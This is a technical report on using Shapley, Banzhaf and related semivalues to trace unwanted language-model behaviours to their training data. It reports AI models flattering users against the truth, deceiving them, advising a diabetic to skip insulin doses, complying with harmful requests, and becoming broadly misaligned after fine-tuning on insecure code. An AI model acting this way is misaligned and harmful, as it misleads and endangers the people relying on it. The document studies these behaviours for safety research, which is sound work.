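# Tracing unwanted model behaviours to training data with Shapley and Banzhaf values

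## What it means to trace a behaviour to training data

Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a trained model's behaviour. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) breaks the task into three choices: which behaviour to explain, which units of data to trace it to, and how to measure the data's influence on it. Semivalues, a family of scores from cooperative game theory, are one way to measure that influence. A semivalue scores an example by how much a measured outcome changes, on average, when the example is added to different subsets of the training data. The best-known semivalues are the Shapley value and the Banzhaf value.

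Such scores are an established way to select and price data. Few studies have tested them directly on the behaviours that worry safety researchers, and much of the relevant evidence comes from other attribution methods.

### Sycophancy, deception and unsafe output

Sycophancy is the tendency of a language model to side with the user at the expense of the truth. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) uses a typical case, in which a user who claims to be a geography professor writes that Bishkek is in Germany and asks which country the assistant thinks it is in. A sycophantic model answers Germany instead of Kyrgyzstan. Sycophancy can also appear a turn later, when the model switches from a correct answer to a wrong one after the user objects. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*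 (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measures this second form with objections that range from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake."

Unwanted model behaviour has reached the public on a large scale at least once. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

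*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) adopts a definition under which a model deceives when its outputs systematically produce or maintain false beliefs in the people who receive them, whether or not it intends to. The paper's example is an assistant that tells a user, "This supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety." The model may lack good information. It may have better information but agree with what the user seems to think, because training rewarded agreement. Or it may pursue some objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the false belief serves. The sentence is the same in all three cases, but the training data behind it would probably differ. The second case is also sycophancy, so the categories overlap.

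Unsafe output is text that could lead to harm if somebody acted on it. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) counts advice as misaligned if it confidently endorses a dangerous course of action, dismisses professional help or leans systematically towards harm. In an example from *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), a person with diabetes asks about the pros and cons of sometimes skipping insulin. The unsafe answer suggests skipping every third dose to give the pancreas a chance to recover, while the safe one warns of a life-threatening complication and tells the person to see a doctor. Unsafe output also includes compliance with a harmful request. Goodfire's *Probe-based data attribution* reports a case of this in the open model OLMo 2 that nobody had deliberately introduced. One version refused certain harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction,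 and the next version, after one more stage of training, complied with them.

### The stages of training

Developers train a language model in stages, each with its own data. At every stage they compute a loss, which measures how badly the model's predictions fit the training data, and a gradient, which measures how quickly the loss rises or falls as each of the model's parameters changes. Training consists of a very large number of small parameter changes that lower the loss.

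Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released with all of its training data, gives a sense of the sizes involved. According to Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, the stages run as follows:

- **Pretraining.** The model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and other text.
- **Mid-training.** The same kind of prediction continues on 100 billion tokens that the developers selected for mathematics, code and question answering. They deliberately mixed in some instructions and worked reasoning. A shorter stage on long documents follows.
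- **Supervised fine-tuning.** The model learns to imitate good answers to prompts, about 2.27 million of them for the smaller of the two reasoning models.
- **Preference training.** The model sees a chosen and a rejected answer to each of 200,000 prompts. No person compared the two. The developers took the chosen answer from a fairly large model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected one from a much smaller model of the same family.
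- **Reinforcement learning.** The model produces its own answers to roughly 100,000 prompts and receives a reward when a program or another model rates them well.

Research in this area often mentions direct preference optimisation (DPO) and low-rank adaptation (LoRA). DPO is a method of preference training that raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, using the model from before that stage as the reference point. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones. It takes little compute, so it is popular in experiments that need many retrained models.

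The stages matter because a search for the cause of a behaviour can only find it in the data it covers. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 saved versions of models from five lineages and found that two forms of sycophancy had different origins. Every pretrained model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and did so more when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. Dropping an answer after a bare objection was largely absent from pretrained models but appeared in every version that had gone through later training. If that is right, deleting fine-tuning data will not fully remove deference to claims in the prompt.

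The effect of the later training stages depends on the recipe, so preference training, though often suspected first, is not always the source of an unwanted behaviour. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, Blank and colleagues found that the rate of switching under pressure rose from 12% after supervised fine-tuning to 32% after DPO. In Tülu 3, another open model, the rate fell slightly at the same stage. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) is consistent with these results. It scores training examples by how closely they align with a direction in the model's internal activity associated with sycophancy, and of three models, only Olmo 3 had preference data that scored higher than its fine-tuning data.

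### The counterfactual question

To say that a training example caused a behaviour is to claim that the model would have behaved differently had it been trained in the same way but without that example. The direct way to test this claim is to train a model without the example and compare its behaviour with the original's.

Skipping this step and searching for training examples that resemble the bad answer sometimes works, but similar examples may have had little influence on the answer, and some of the influential ones may not resemble it.

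Training examples can cause a behaviour without resembling it. Blank and colleagues found hardly anything that looked like sycophancy in the preference data for Olmo 3. Only 4% of the examples were conversations of more than one turn, only 11 examples involved a user correcting a fact, and in none of those 11 did the assistant abandon a correct answer to please the user. The chosen and rejected answers agreed with users about equally often (about 6% in each case). Training on this data still more than doubled the rate of sycophancy. When they trained on pairs from the two Qwen3 models alone, the rate was 35%. With the labels reversed, so that the small model's answers became the chosen ones, it was 0.6%. A search for texts that resemble a sycophantic answer would return much the same results from either version of this dataset.

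Emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful data leads to broadly harmful behaviour, is a starker case. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 Python coding requests answered with insecure code made it misaligned on questions unrelated to code. Fine-tuning on incorrect advice had a similar effect, and subtly wrong advice produced slightly more misalignment than cartoonishly wrong advice. So the most obviously bad training examples need not be the ones that cause the most misalignment.

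A training example can also resemble a behaviour without influencing it. If a model already gives a certain kind of sycophantic answer before a stage of training begins, it will learn little from one more example of that kind. Kowal and colleagues point out that a fast method that scores examples only by how strongly they express a trait can rank data highly for resembling what the model already produces, even though training on such data changes little.

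The wording of an example may not even show whether it is deceptive. One of the test sets that Bajwa and Poesio use contains pairs in which the user's question and the assistant's answer are byte-for-byte identical. Only the background information that the assistant received beforehand differs, and it makes the answer honest in one case and deceptive in the other.

### Players, coalitions and utility

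Game theory provides terms for stating the counterfactual question. A *player* is the unit that receives a score, which may be one training example, a group of examples or a whole data source. A *coalition* is a subset of the players used to train a real or hypothetical model. The *utility function* U assigns each coalition a number, here the strength of the behaviour in a model trained on it. High utility is undesirable here because it means more sycophancy or more dangerous advice.

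Take a fine-tuning set of three examples. In A and in B, which are near-duplicates, an assistant drops a correct answer as soon as the user objects. In C an assistant politely keeps to its answer. The utility is the percentage of test conversations in which the trained model gives up a correct answer, and the empty coalition stands for the model before fine-tuning. With invented numbers, the eight possible coalitions might look like this:

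| Training examples | Utility (% of correct answers given up) |
| --- | --- |
| none | 10 |
| A | 30 |
| B | 30 |
| C | 5 |
| A, B | 32 |
| A, C | 17 |
| B, C | 17 |
| A, B, C | 20 |

The *marginal contribution* of player i to a coalition S is the change in utility when i joins, U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S). Example A has four, adding 20 points to the empty coalition, 2 to B alone, 12 to C alone, and 3 to B and C together. A semivalue of example A is a weighted average of these four numbers.

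The *leave-one-out score* uses only the last of them. It is the drop in utility when player i is removed from the full set N, or U(N) − U(N \ {i}). A and B each score 20 − 17 = 3. C scores 20 − 32 = −12 because including it reduces the behaviour. These scores understate the combined effect of A and B. Deleting both lowers the rate from 20% to 5%, a drop of 15 points, while their scores add up to only 6. Deleting just one has little effect because the other still trains the model towards the same behaviour. Real training sets are full of near-duplicates, which is the main reason to look at smaller coalitions as well as the full one.

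Players can also combine to produce an effect that none of them has alone. Willison (2025) highlights a passage in OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, which says that several changes that had each looked beneficial may together have made the model sycophantic. The changes included fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so some of the players were design decisions.

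Attribution to data gives no score to a cause outside the set of players. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and similar creatures unusually often. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that an optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, and that the mentions were traced to a reward signal that happened to favour creature metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* says that the company both removed the signal and filtered training data containing creature-words, so the episode does not show what the filtering achieved alone.

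Each exact entry in the table requires a trained model, and there is one entry for every coalition. Three players have eight coalitions, 20 players have more than a million, and each further player doubles the number.

### Three aims of attribution

People ask for attribution scores with different purposes in mind, and a method that serves one purpose may fail at another.

One purpose is to value data for general performance. The utility is then a measure such as test accuracy, and the scores help a developer select data or pay the people who supplied it. A high value does not show that an example is safe. When Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a public collection of human-written conversations, its score on a test of conversational ability rose from 38 to 67. Its score for harmful answers also rose slightly, from about 0.5 to about 2.3.

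Another purpose is to explain a single output, for instance by finding the document from which a model learned a fact. Resemblance can be a decent guide for this. Kowal and colleagues cite earlier work in which plain word matching rivalled influence functions (gradient-based estimates of an example's effect) at tracing facts. But an explanation of one output can miss the behaviour of interest. In their example, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with advice on buying and using a weapon, along with remarks about identity checks and free-speech law. The topics that influence functions ranked highest included legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences. Some of these may well explain the incidental remarks, but they do little to explain the violent advice.

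For safety, tracing should find data whose removal changes a behaviour across many prompts, and this report uses that as its standard of success. A removal test checks this by comparing the behaviour of two retrained models, one trained without the top-scored examples and the other without an equal number of random examples. The random deletion is essential because training on less data can weaken a behaviour regardless of which examples are removed. The test measures the effect of deleting the examples as a group, because deleting them individually can miss it. Deleting A alone from the small dataset above, for example, would have shown almost no effect.

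Several families of methods can produce the scores. Retraining methods, which include exact semivalues, train models on different subsets of the data and compare the results. Gradient methods use the gradients of one model to estimate what such retraining would show. Activation methods compare the internal activity that a training example produces in the model with the pattern of activity that accompanies the behaviour. Judge methods use a language model to rate each example for the trait according to a written rubric.

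## Shapley, Banzhaf and other semivalues

In a training set of n examples, each example has 2^(n − 1) marginal contributions, one for every coalition of the others. A semivalue averages these within each coalition size, giving n averages, and then takes a weighted average of those. Semivalues differ only in the weights.

### The formula and its weights

Let ω(k) be the weight on coalitions of k other players. No weight is negative, and together they add up to 1. In the form that *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) uses, the score of player i is

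φ(i) = Σ [ω(|S|) / C(n − 1, |S|)] × [U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S)]

The sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i. |S| is the number of players in S, and C(n − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k players from the other n − 1. Dividing by C(n − 1, k) turns the sum over coalitions of size k into an average.

| Semivalue | Weight ω(k) on coalitions of k other players |
| --- | --- |
| Leave-one-out | 1 if k = n − 1, otherwise 0 |
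| Shapley | 1/n |
| Banzhaf | C(n − 1, k) / 2^(n − 1) |
| Beta Shapley (α, β) | C(n − 1, k) × beta(k + β, n − 1 − k + α) / beta(α, β) |

For whole numbers, beta(a, b) is (a − 1)!(b − 1)!/(a + b − 1)!.

The Banzhaf value gives every coalition the same weight, so most of its weight falls on middle-sized coalitions, which are the most numerous. With 1,000 examples, more than 99% of the weight falls on coalitions of 450 to 550 examples. The Shapley value gives each coalition size the same total weight, so only about a tenth of its weight falls in that range.

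Beta Shapley is a family of semivalues with two parameters, α and β. Setting both to 1 gives the Shapley value. A larger α shifts weight towards small coalitions, and a larger β shifts it towards large ones, until the score approaches leave-one-out. Kwon and Zou (2021) proposed the family in *Beta Shapley* because they found small coalitions more informative. They took sets of 200 labelled examples, gave 10% of the examples a wrong label and measured marginal contributions to accuracy. The contributions of mislabelled and correct examples were clearly different in small coalitions, but overlapped on every dataset in coalitions of more than about 150.

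*Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general form of the weights, which is equivalent to drawing random coalitions. First a probability t is chosen, then each of the other players joins the coalition with probability t. A player's score is its expected marginal contribution to that coalition. For the Shapley value, t is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. For the Banzhaf value, t is always one half, so the score compares models trained on random halves of the data. Leave-one-out corresponds to t = 1, and fixing t at some other number gives a weighted Banzhaf value.

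One drawback of giving weight to small coalitions is that a training procedure designed for the full dataset may make no sense on a handful of examples. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, point out that somebody has to decide what utility such coalitions get, and that the decision can go unnoticed. For instance, the software package OpenDataVal ignores coalitions of fewer than five examples by default. The problem is less serious for fine-tuning than for pretraining, because a model fine-tuned on three examples can still hold a conversation. The rate of sycophancy is meaningless for a model that was pretrained on three documents and can't hold one.

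### A worked example

In the three-example fine-tuning set introduced earlier, A adds 20 percentage points to the empty coalition, 2 to B alone, 12 to C alone, and 3 to B and C together. Its average contribution is therefore 20 points for coalitions of size zero, 7 for size one and 3 for size two.

The Shapley value of A is the average of these three numbers, (20 + 7 + 3)/3 = 10. Its Banzhaf value is the average of the four marginal contributions, (20 + 2 + 12 + 3)/4 = 9.25. B, a near-duplicate of A, has the same scores. The marginal contributions of C are −5 to the empty coalition, −13 to A, −13 to B and −12 to A and B together. Its Shapley value is therefore (−5 − 13 − 12)/3 = −10, and its Banzhaf value is −43/4 = −10.75.

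| Semivalue | A | B | C | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave-one-out | 3 | 3 | −12 | −6 |
| Beta Shapley (1, 4) | 5.2 | 5.2 | −11.8 | −1.4 |
| Banzhaf | 9.25 | 9.25 | −10.75 | 7.75 |
| Shapley | 10 | 10 | −10 | 10 |
| Beta Shapley (4, 1) | 15.4 | 15.4 | −7.6 | 23.2 |

All five semivalues rank A and B above C, but A's score varies fivefold among them because A matters a great deal when B is absent and very little when B is present.

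### The axioms, and whether efficiency matters

The usual argument for these scores is that they follow from a few reasonable requirements, or axioms. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, list four:

- **Dummy player.** If an example changes the utility by the same amount c whichever coalition it joins, its score is c. An example that never changes anything scores 0.
- **Symmetry.** If two examples have the same effect on every coalition that contains neither, their scores are equal, as with A and B above.
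- **Linearity.** The scores for a weighted sum of utilities are the weighted sum of the scores. If the utility is a rate of sycophancy averaged over 500 test prompts, an example's score is the average of its 500 scores for the single prompts.
- **Efficiency.** The scores of all players add up to U(N) − U(∅), the total change that training on the full set N produces. In the worked example this is 20 − 10 = 10 points.

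Only the Shapley value satisfies all four. The semivalues are the methods that satisfy the three other than efficiency and never give a negative score to an example that never lowers the utility.

Kwon and Zou argue that efficiency is not essential in machine learning. Doubling every Shapley value violates efficiency but preserves the ranking of the examples, which is all that many applications use. Wang and Jia add that a utility such as test accuracy is not money, so the scores need not divide it exactly. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, however, keeps to Shapley values in its experiments because they satisfy efficiency, and notes that other weights change what the scores mean.

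The doubling argument is correct, but giving up efficiency allows much more than rescaling. Kwon and Zou themselves prove that two semivalues with the same sum for every utility function are identical, so fixing the total also fixes the weight on each coalition size. Without that requirement, somebody has to choose the weights on other grounds, and the choice can change the ranking. Wang and Jia looked for mislabelled examples in the bottom tenth of scores. Shapley values achieved a higher F1 score (a measure of detection accuracy from 0 to 1) than Banzhaf values on a fraud dataset, 0.65 against 0.47, but a lower one on the image dataset CIFAR-10, 0.15 against 0.22.

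A removal test uses only the ranking, so efficiency is no reason to prefer the Shapley value for that test. Efficiency matters more for claims that a data source accounts for, say, 40% of the rise in a behaviour. Even then, the percentage is a conventional way of dividing the total and does not predict the effect of deleting the source. The Shapley values of A and B add up to 20 points, but deleting both lowers the behaviour by only 15.

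Instead of efficiency, the Banzhaf value has a property that Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, describe as 2-efficiency. If two players merge into one, the merged player's score is the sum of their separate scores. When A and B merge, the pair adds 22 points to the empty coalition and 15 to C, so its Banzhaf value is 18.5, the sum of their separate values of 9.25 each. The pair's Shapley value is also 18.5, but the separate Shapley values of A and B add up to 20. The 15-point drop from deleting both is the merged pair's leave-one-out score.

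### Behaviours taught by many near-duplicates

A model usually learns an unwanted behaviour from many similar examples. Suppose that n examples are interchangeable, and that the behaviour appears at strength u once the training data contain at least m of them. The marginal contribution of one of these examples is u when it joins a coalition that already holds exactly m − 1 of the others, and 0 otherwise. Its score is therefore u × ω(m − 1), where ω(m − 1) is the weight on coalitions of size m − 1.

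If any single example is enough (m = 1), leave-one-out gives every example 0 as long as there is more than one. The Shapley value is u/n and the Banzhaf value u/2^(n − 1). For a higher threshold the Shapley value is still u/n, and the Banzhaf value becomes u × C(n − 1, m − 1)/2^(n − 1). With n = 10 and u = 1, the scores per example are:

| Semivalue | 1 of 10 is enough | At least 5 of 10 | All 10 |
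| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Banzhaf | 0.002 | 0.246 | 0.002 |
| Beta Shapley (4, 1) | 0.308 | 0.078 | 0.001 |

The numbers are the same if the ten examples sit among thousands of others that do not interact with them.

Suppose the data also contain one unrelated example that always raises the behaviour by 0.01. If any one of the ten near-duplicates is enough to produce the behaviour, each has a Banzhaf value of 0.002, lower than the unrelated example's 0.01. Yet deleting all ten lowers the behaviour by 1, while deleting the unrelated example lowers it by only 0.01. Shapley values rank the ten above the unrelated example, but this advantage shrinks as the cluster grows. With 1,000 near-duplicates, each has a Shapley value of 0.001, which is below the unrelated example's 0.01.

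Real fine-tuning probably falls between the columns of the table. One example rarely instils a behaviour, but a large cluster may hold far more examples than the model needs. If the behaviour requires any 500 of 1,000 near-duplicates, each has a Banzhaf value of about 0.025, 25 times its Shapley value. If it requires only 100, the Banzhaf value is practically zero, because a random half of the data nearly always contains about 500 of them and one more or less makes no difference. A weighted Banzhaf value with t = 0.1 would give each about 0.04, but nobody knows the right t in advance. Wang and Jia recommend the ordinary Banzhaf value because it has the largest safety margin of any semivalue, meaning that it tolerates the most noise in the utilities before two players swap ranks, but this doesn't help when the noiseless score is itself close to zero.

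Even with a correct ranking, deleting too few examples can leave the behaviour unchanged. If any one of ten examples is enough to cause it, deleting nine has no effect. In general, if any m of n examples are enough, the behaviour disappears only after n − m + 1 are deleted. When any 100 of 1,000 examples are enough, 901 must be deleted. A removal test limited to 500 deletions would show no effect and might lead investigators to rule out the data that caused the behaviour.

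Much of the literature on duplicates comes from data markets, where buyers do not want to reward copying. Han and colleagues consider a seller who copies a dataset and offers it under several names. They show that, in games with diminishing returns, copying can raise the seller's total Shapley payoff. The Banzhaf value is safer for the buyer because the seller's total payoff does not grow with the number of copies. An auditor who wants to find every copy of a harmful example has the opposite preference. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) objects that symmetry lets someone who merely copies a dataset claim half its value. This is harmless when tracing a behaviour, because the copy teaches the behaviour as well as the original does.

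The choice of semivalue matters less when training examples overlap less. *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making* (2025) measures this overlap by the curvature c of a utility with diminishing returns. If an example has effect u on its own, its marginal contribution to the full set is at least (1 − c)u. Every semivalue is a weighted average of the example's marginal contributions, so it lies between (1 − c)u and u, and all semivalues nearly agree when c is near 0. When any one of several examples is enough to produce the behaviour, c is 1 and an example's score can fall anywhere between 0 and u.

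One remedy is to group near-duplicates and score each group as one player. If a group contains everything that teaches the behaviour, every semivalue gives it the full score u. But it is hard to know which examples belong together. Their wording is an unreliable guide, because the preference data that made Olmo 3 more sycophantic hardly looked sycophantic.

### When the top scores pick the wrong set

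A removal test deletes a set of examples, but a semivalue gives each example its own score. Most research on whether high-scoring examples make a good set is about data selection, where a developer wants the k examples that train the best model.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, prove that Shapley values alone cannot guarantee a better-than-chance guess about which of two data subsets has the higher utility. The result holds for any two different subsets, neither of them empty or complete, and for any procedure that guesses from the Shapley values alone. It limits the sum of two worst-case success rates, one across utility functions for which the first subset is at least as good and the other across those for which the second is better. The sum cannot exceed 1, which tossing a coin already achieves. This limit arises because very different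 utility functions can produce the same Shapley values. A utility function on n examples consists of 2^n − 1 numbers (taking the empty coalition as 0), but there are only n Shapley values. The proof extends to leave-one-out and Banzhaf values.

Their example has three players and a test that covers three topics equally. In the first case, each player holds data on a different topic. In the second, players 1 and 2 both hold the same data on two topics, and player 3 holds data on the third. Every player has a Shapley value and a Banzhaf value of 1/3 in both cases. But in the second case, players 1 and 2 together cover only two topics, while players 1 and 3 together cover all three.

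The same ambiguity affects deletion. Suppose the three topics are three kinds of question on which the training data make a model sycophantic. In the second world, deleting players 1 and 2 leaves the model sycophantic on one kind of question, while deleting players 1 and 3 leaves it sycophantic on two. The scores give no reason to prefer either deletion.

This is a worst case over all conceivable utility functions, and real training produces only some of them. Wang and colleagues identify a class for which selection by Shapley value is optimal, which they call monotonically transformed modular functions. Each example i has a fixed weight w(i), and the utility depends only on the sum of the weights:

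U(S) = f(w₀ + Σ w(i)), summed over the examples i in S

Here f is any increasing function, so it may have a threshold or level off. For such a utility, the k examples with the highest Shapley values are the best set of size k, for every k. Deleting these k examples is also optimal, because it leaves the set with the smallest total weight. The proof only requires positive weights on coalitions, so it also works for the Banzhaf value.

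The class fits a behaviour that every example pushes up or down along a single scale. It excludes behaviours with several independent causes. In the second world above, player 2 has more effect alone than player 3, so player 2 would need the larger weight. But when player 1 is already present, only player 3 adds anything, so player 3 would need the larger weight. A measure of sycophancy that mixes deference to claimed experts with giving in to objections could easily have this structure.

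A second favourable case is a mixture of clean and bad data. If swapping a bad example for a clean one never lowers the utility, Shapley values rank all the clean examples above the bad ones, and the clean set is the best of its size. Wang and colleagues tested this with logistic regression, a simple classifier, estimating the Shapley values by training on 40,000 subsets. On datasets with no added errors, the examples with the highest values did about as well as an average random subset, and far worse than the best of 50,000 random subsets. When many labels were wrong, the highest-valued examples matched or beat the best random subset.

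Unwanted behaviour sometimes has this favourable form, for instance when somebody has mixed harmful advice into an ordinary fine-tuning set. To check for it, Wang and colleagues fit a function of the favourable class to the utilities they have already computed and measure how much variation it leaves unexplained. Across 200 versions of each dataset with different error rates, selection tended to be better when the fit was closer. When the fit was poor, selection sometimes worked and sometimes failed.

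Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, attribute the failures of Shapley-based selection to the use of a single score for each example. By linearity, that score is an average over test cases, so it does not show which ones the example affects. Selecting the examples with the highest averages can yield many duplicates, or examples from a single class. Tian and colleagues keep a separate score for each test case. They select examples one at a time, giving less weight to an example if it helps on test cases that the selection already covers well. This did better than ordinary Shapley selection in all their experiments, which included language models of up to 7 billion parameters. Ordinary Banzhaf selection was also no better than random in some settings. An auditor tracing a behaviour should therefore keep the scores for individual prompts,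 which take almost no extra computation once the models have been trained. No one in this line of work has tested the idea for deleting the training examples that cause a behaviour.

Li and colleagues also blame linearity for poor rankings. They found two utility functions on four players for which the Shapley ranking was the best possible by their measure, which adds up the utility as players join in ranked order. For the sum of the two functions, the Shapley ranking was the worst possible. Random search found this example instantly, so such cases are not rare among arbitrary functions, but this is little evidence of how often training produces them.

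Brajovic, Kreplin and Huber (2026) show in *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* that overlap between examples can make pruning work badly. Pruning deletes low-scoring examples to shrink a dataset without losing accuracy. They assume that the data fall into clusters and that one example from a cluster is enough for the model to get the corresponding test cases right. The formulas for redundant examples then apply to each cluster separately. If all clusters are equally useful, examples in large clusters score lowest, so pruning removes them first. This does no harm until a cluster loses its last example, when accuracy drops sharply. It is therefore better to keep one example from every cluster for as long as possible.

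They found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, with Banzhaf values estimated from either 1,000 or 10,000 trained models. Pruning with either set of scores beat random pruning until about half the data was gone. After that, the scores from 10,000 models did much worse than random, while the scores from 1,000 models stayed slightly ahead. More models should give a more accurate estimate, so the problem seems to be using the Banzhaf value itself to guide pruning. The scores from 1,000 models plausibly did better because their larger errors spread the deletions over more clusters.

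In a wider comparison on six small datasets, Brajovic and colleagues trained models on 5% to 30% of the data. Models trained on the examples with the highest Banzhaf values were more accurate on average than models trained on random examples in only 12 of 36 settings, and many of the differences were small.

To trace an unwanted behaviour, an auditor deletes the highest-ranked examples first, rather than the lowest-ranked as in pruning. Brajovic and colleagues note that Shapley-based scores often have a stronger effect in that direction, which is encouraging. But the bias against large clusters is still a problem, because if a model learns a behaviour from thousands of near-duplicates, each may score so low that the auditor deletes them last.

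## How the score depends on the way behaviour is measured

Every marginal contribution depends on the utility function. Sycophancy has no natural unit, and two reasonable ways of measuring it can give different training examples the highest scores.

### Four measures of sycophancy

In the example where the user claims to be a geography professor and says Bishkek is in Germany, an auditor could measure sycophancy in four ways. The first is to compute the model's loss on a prewritten sycophantic answer and reverse the sign, so that a higher number means more sycophancy. The second is to compare the probabilities of "Germany" and "Kyrgyzstan". The third is to let the model answer freely and have an LLM judge (a language model with a written rubric) label the answer. The fourth is to use a probe, a direction fitted to the model's internal activations to detect a trait.

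| Measure | What it captures | What it misses | Differentiable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss on fixed sycophantic answers | How probable certain sycophantic texts are | Sycophancy in other words; whether an honest answer is more probable still | Yes |
| Log-odds of a sycophantic over an honest answer | Which of two given answers the model favours | Any answer that is neither of the two | Yes |
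| Judged rate | How often freely written answers are sycophantic | Shifts too small to change the sampled answers; whatever the judge misreads | Not directly |
| Activation along a probe direction | An internal pattern that accompanied sycophancy when the probe was fitted | Whether the answer is in fact sycophantic | Yes |

The last column matters because gradient methods need a measure with a derivative. Kowal and colleagues list this as a requirement, and replace the usual loss on test answers with activation along a direction. A judged rate is computed from yes-or-no labels, so a tiny change in the parameters usually doesn't change it. The expected rate does have a gradient, but estimating that gradient takes many sampled answers. Any number can be used as the utility for semivalues computed by retraining.

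Scoring a fixed answer also takes less compute than generating one. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) explains that a model can score a fixed text in one forward pass but generates an answer one token at a time.

The loss on a sycophantic answer can fall for reasons unrelated to sycophancy. A training example that teaches the model a chatty style, for instance, makes both sycophantic and honest chatty answers more probable. Subtracting the loss on the sycophantic answer from the loss on a matched honest answer removes much of this effect and gives the log-odds, ln[P(sycophantic)/P(honest)].

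Log-odds also need a control. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, inserted a verdict on a moral question into the conversation as if the assistant had given it, then tested whether the model would abandon it. An early version of Olmo 3 did so with a probability of about 70% after the user stated the opposite opinion and 46% after a neutral remark, so only about 24 percentage points were due to the user's opinion. *BASIL* (2025) uses a different control, measuring how the log-odds change when a belief comes from the user rather than a third party.

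The wording of the two options can also distort the score. When *Don't Blame The Preferences* steered models strongly along a sycophancy direction, the models tended to answer "Agree" even on items where the sycophantic answer was to disagree. A utility based on such items could give high scores to training examples that only make the word "agree" more likely. The paper also discards results in which the combined probability of the two options falls below half its normal level, because the log-odds then describe answers that the model hardly ever gives.

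Probes are the furthest from what users see. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, adding the sycophancy direction to the activations of SmolLM3, a small open model, raised its judged sycophancy by 26.5 points on a 100-point scale. In Olmo 3, adding the direction raised the score by 0.8 points (standard error 3.4), although subtracting it lowered the score by 11. These figures are rough because they come from only 20 prompts, but they show that a direction can track a behaviour well in one model and poorly in another. This is a problem for semivalues, which compare many retrained models, because a probe fitted to one model may not measure the same thing in another. Refitting the probe for each model would mean scoring each coalition with a different measure.

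### Percentages or log-odds

Even when two measures always agree on which of two models is more sycophantic, they can rank training examples differently. Suppose a model trained on example D alone is sycophantic 2% of the time, and one trained on E alone 8%. Adding a third example F to each raises the rates to 60% for D and F, and 50% for E and F. With three players, the Shapley value of D minus that of E is

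½ × [U(D) − U(E)] + ½ × [U(D, F) − U(E, F)]

The other utilities cancel out, and the formula for the difference in Banzhaf values is the same. In percentage points, the difference is ½ × (−6) + ½ × 10 = 2, so D ranks first. In log-odds, it is ½ × (−1.45) + ½ × 0.41 = −0.52, so E ranks first.

Log-odds give more weight to changes near 0% and 100% than percentages do. A rise from 0.1% to 1% in log-odds terms counts for about as much as one from 9% to 50%. Huang and Cai use log-odds to compare individual questions because, on the probability scale, a question that the model already answers one way almost every time looks insensitive to pressure. Log-odds therefore suit a search for the origins of a rare behaviour, but percentages better reflect how many users are affected.

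### What counts as sycophancy

Agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user is wrong. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore give their judge reference information on whether each claim is valid, and count agreement as inappropriate only if the claim called for correction. When they applied the judge to HH-RLHF, a public collection of human preferences from Anthropic, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 14.5 points for valid factual claims but only 3.4 for invalid moral or interpersonal claims. A utility that counts all agreement would probably attribute more of the unwanted behaviour to such data than one that counts only inappropriate agreement. In another collection, Chatbot Arena, the gap for invalid moral claims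 was 23.4 points, so the stricter utility would still attribute some of the behaviour to that data.

*FIGS* (2026) raises a similar objection to tests that look for warm or agreeable wording, because they count the removal of appropriate warmth as an improvement. An auditor using such a test might delete examples of ordinary kindness.

The choice of test can reverse the direction of an effect. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, preference training lowered Tülu 3's sycophancy by 5.8 points on a test in which the user disputes a correct answer, and raised it by 7.2 points on a test in which the user states an opinion. The same preference data would therefore get a negative leave-one-out score on the first test and a positive one on the second. *PARROT* (2025) reports that the tests in the Syco-bench benchmark correlate with one another at less than 0.3.

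The form of the prompt also affects the measured behaviour. *Pander Score* (2026) tested 18 models and found that all of them went along with claims much more readily when given instructions than in conversation. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a finding that switching between multiple-choice and open-ended questions changes measured safety by 5 to 20 points.

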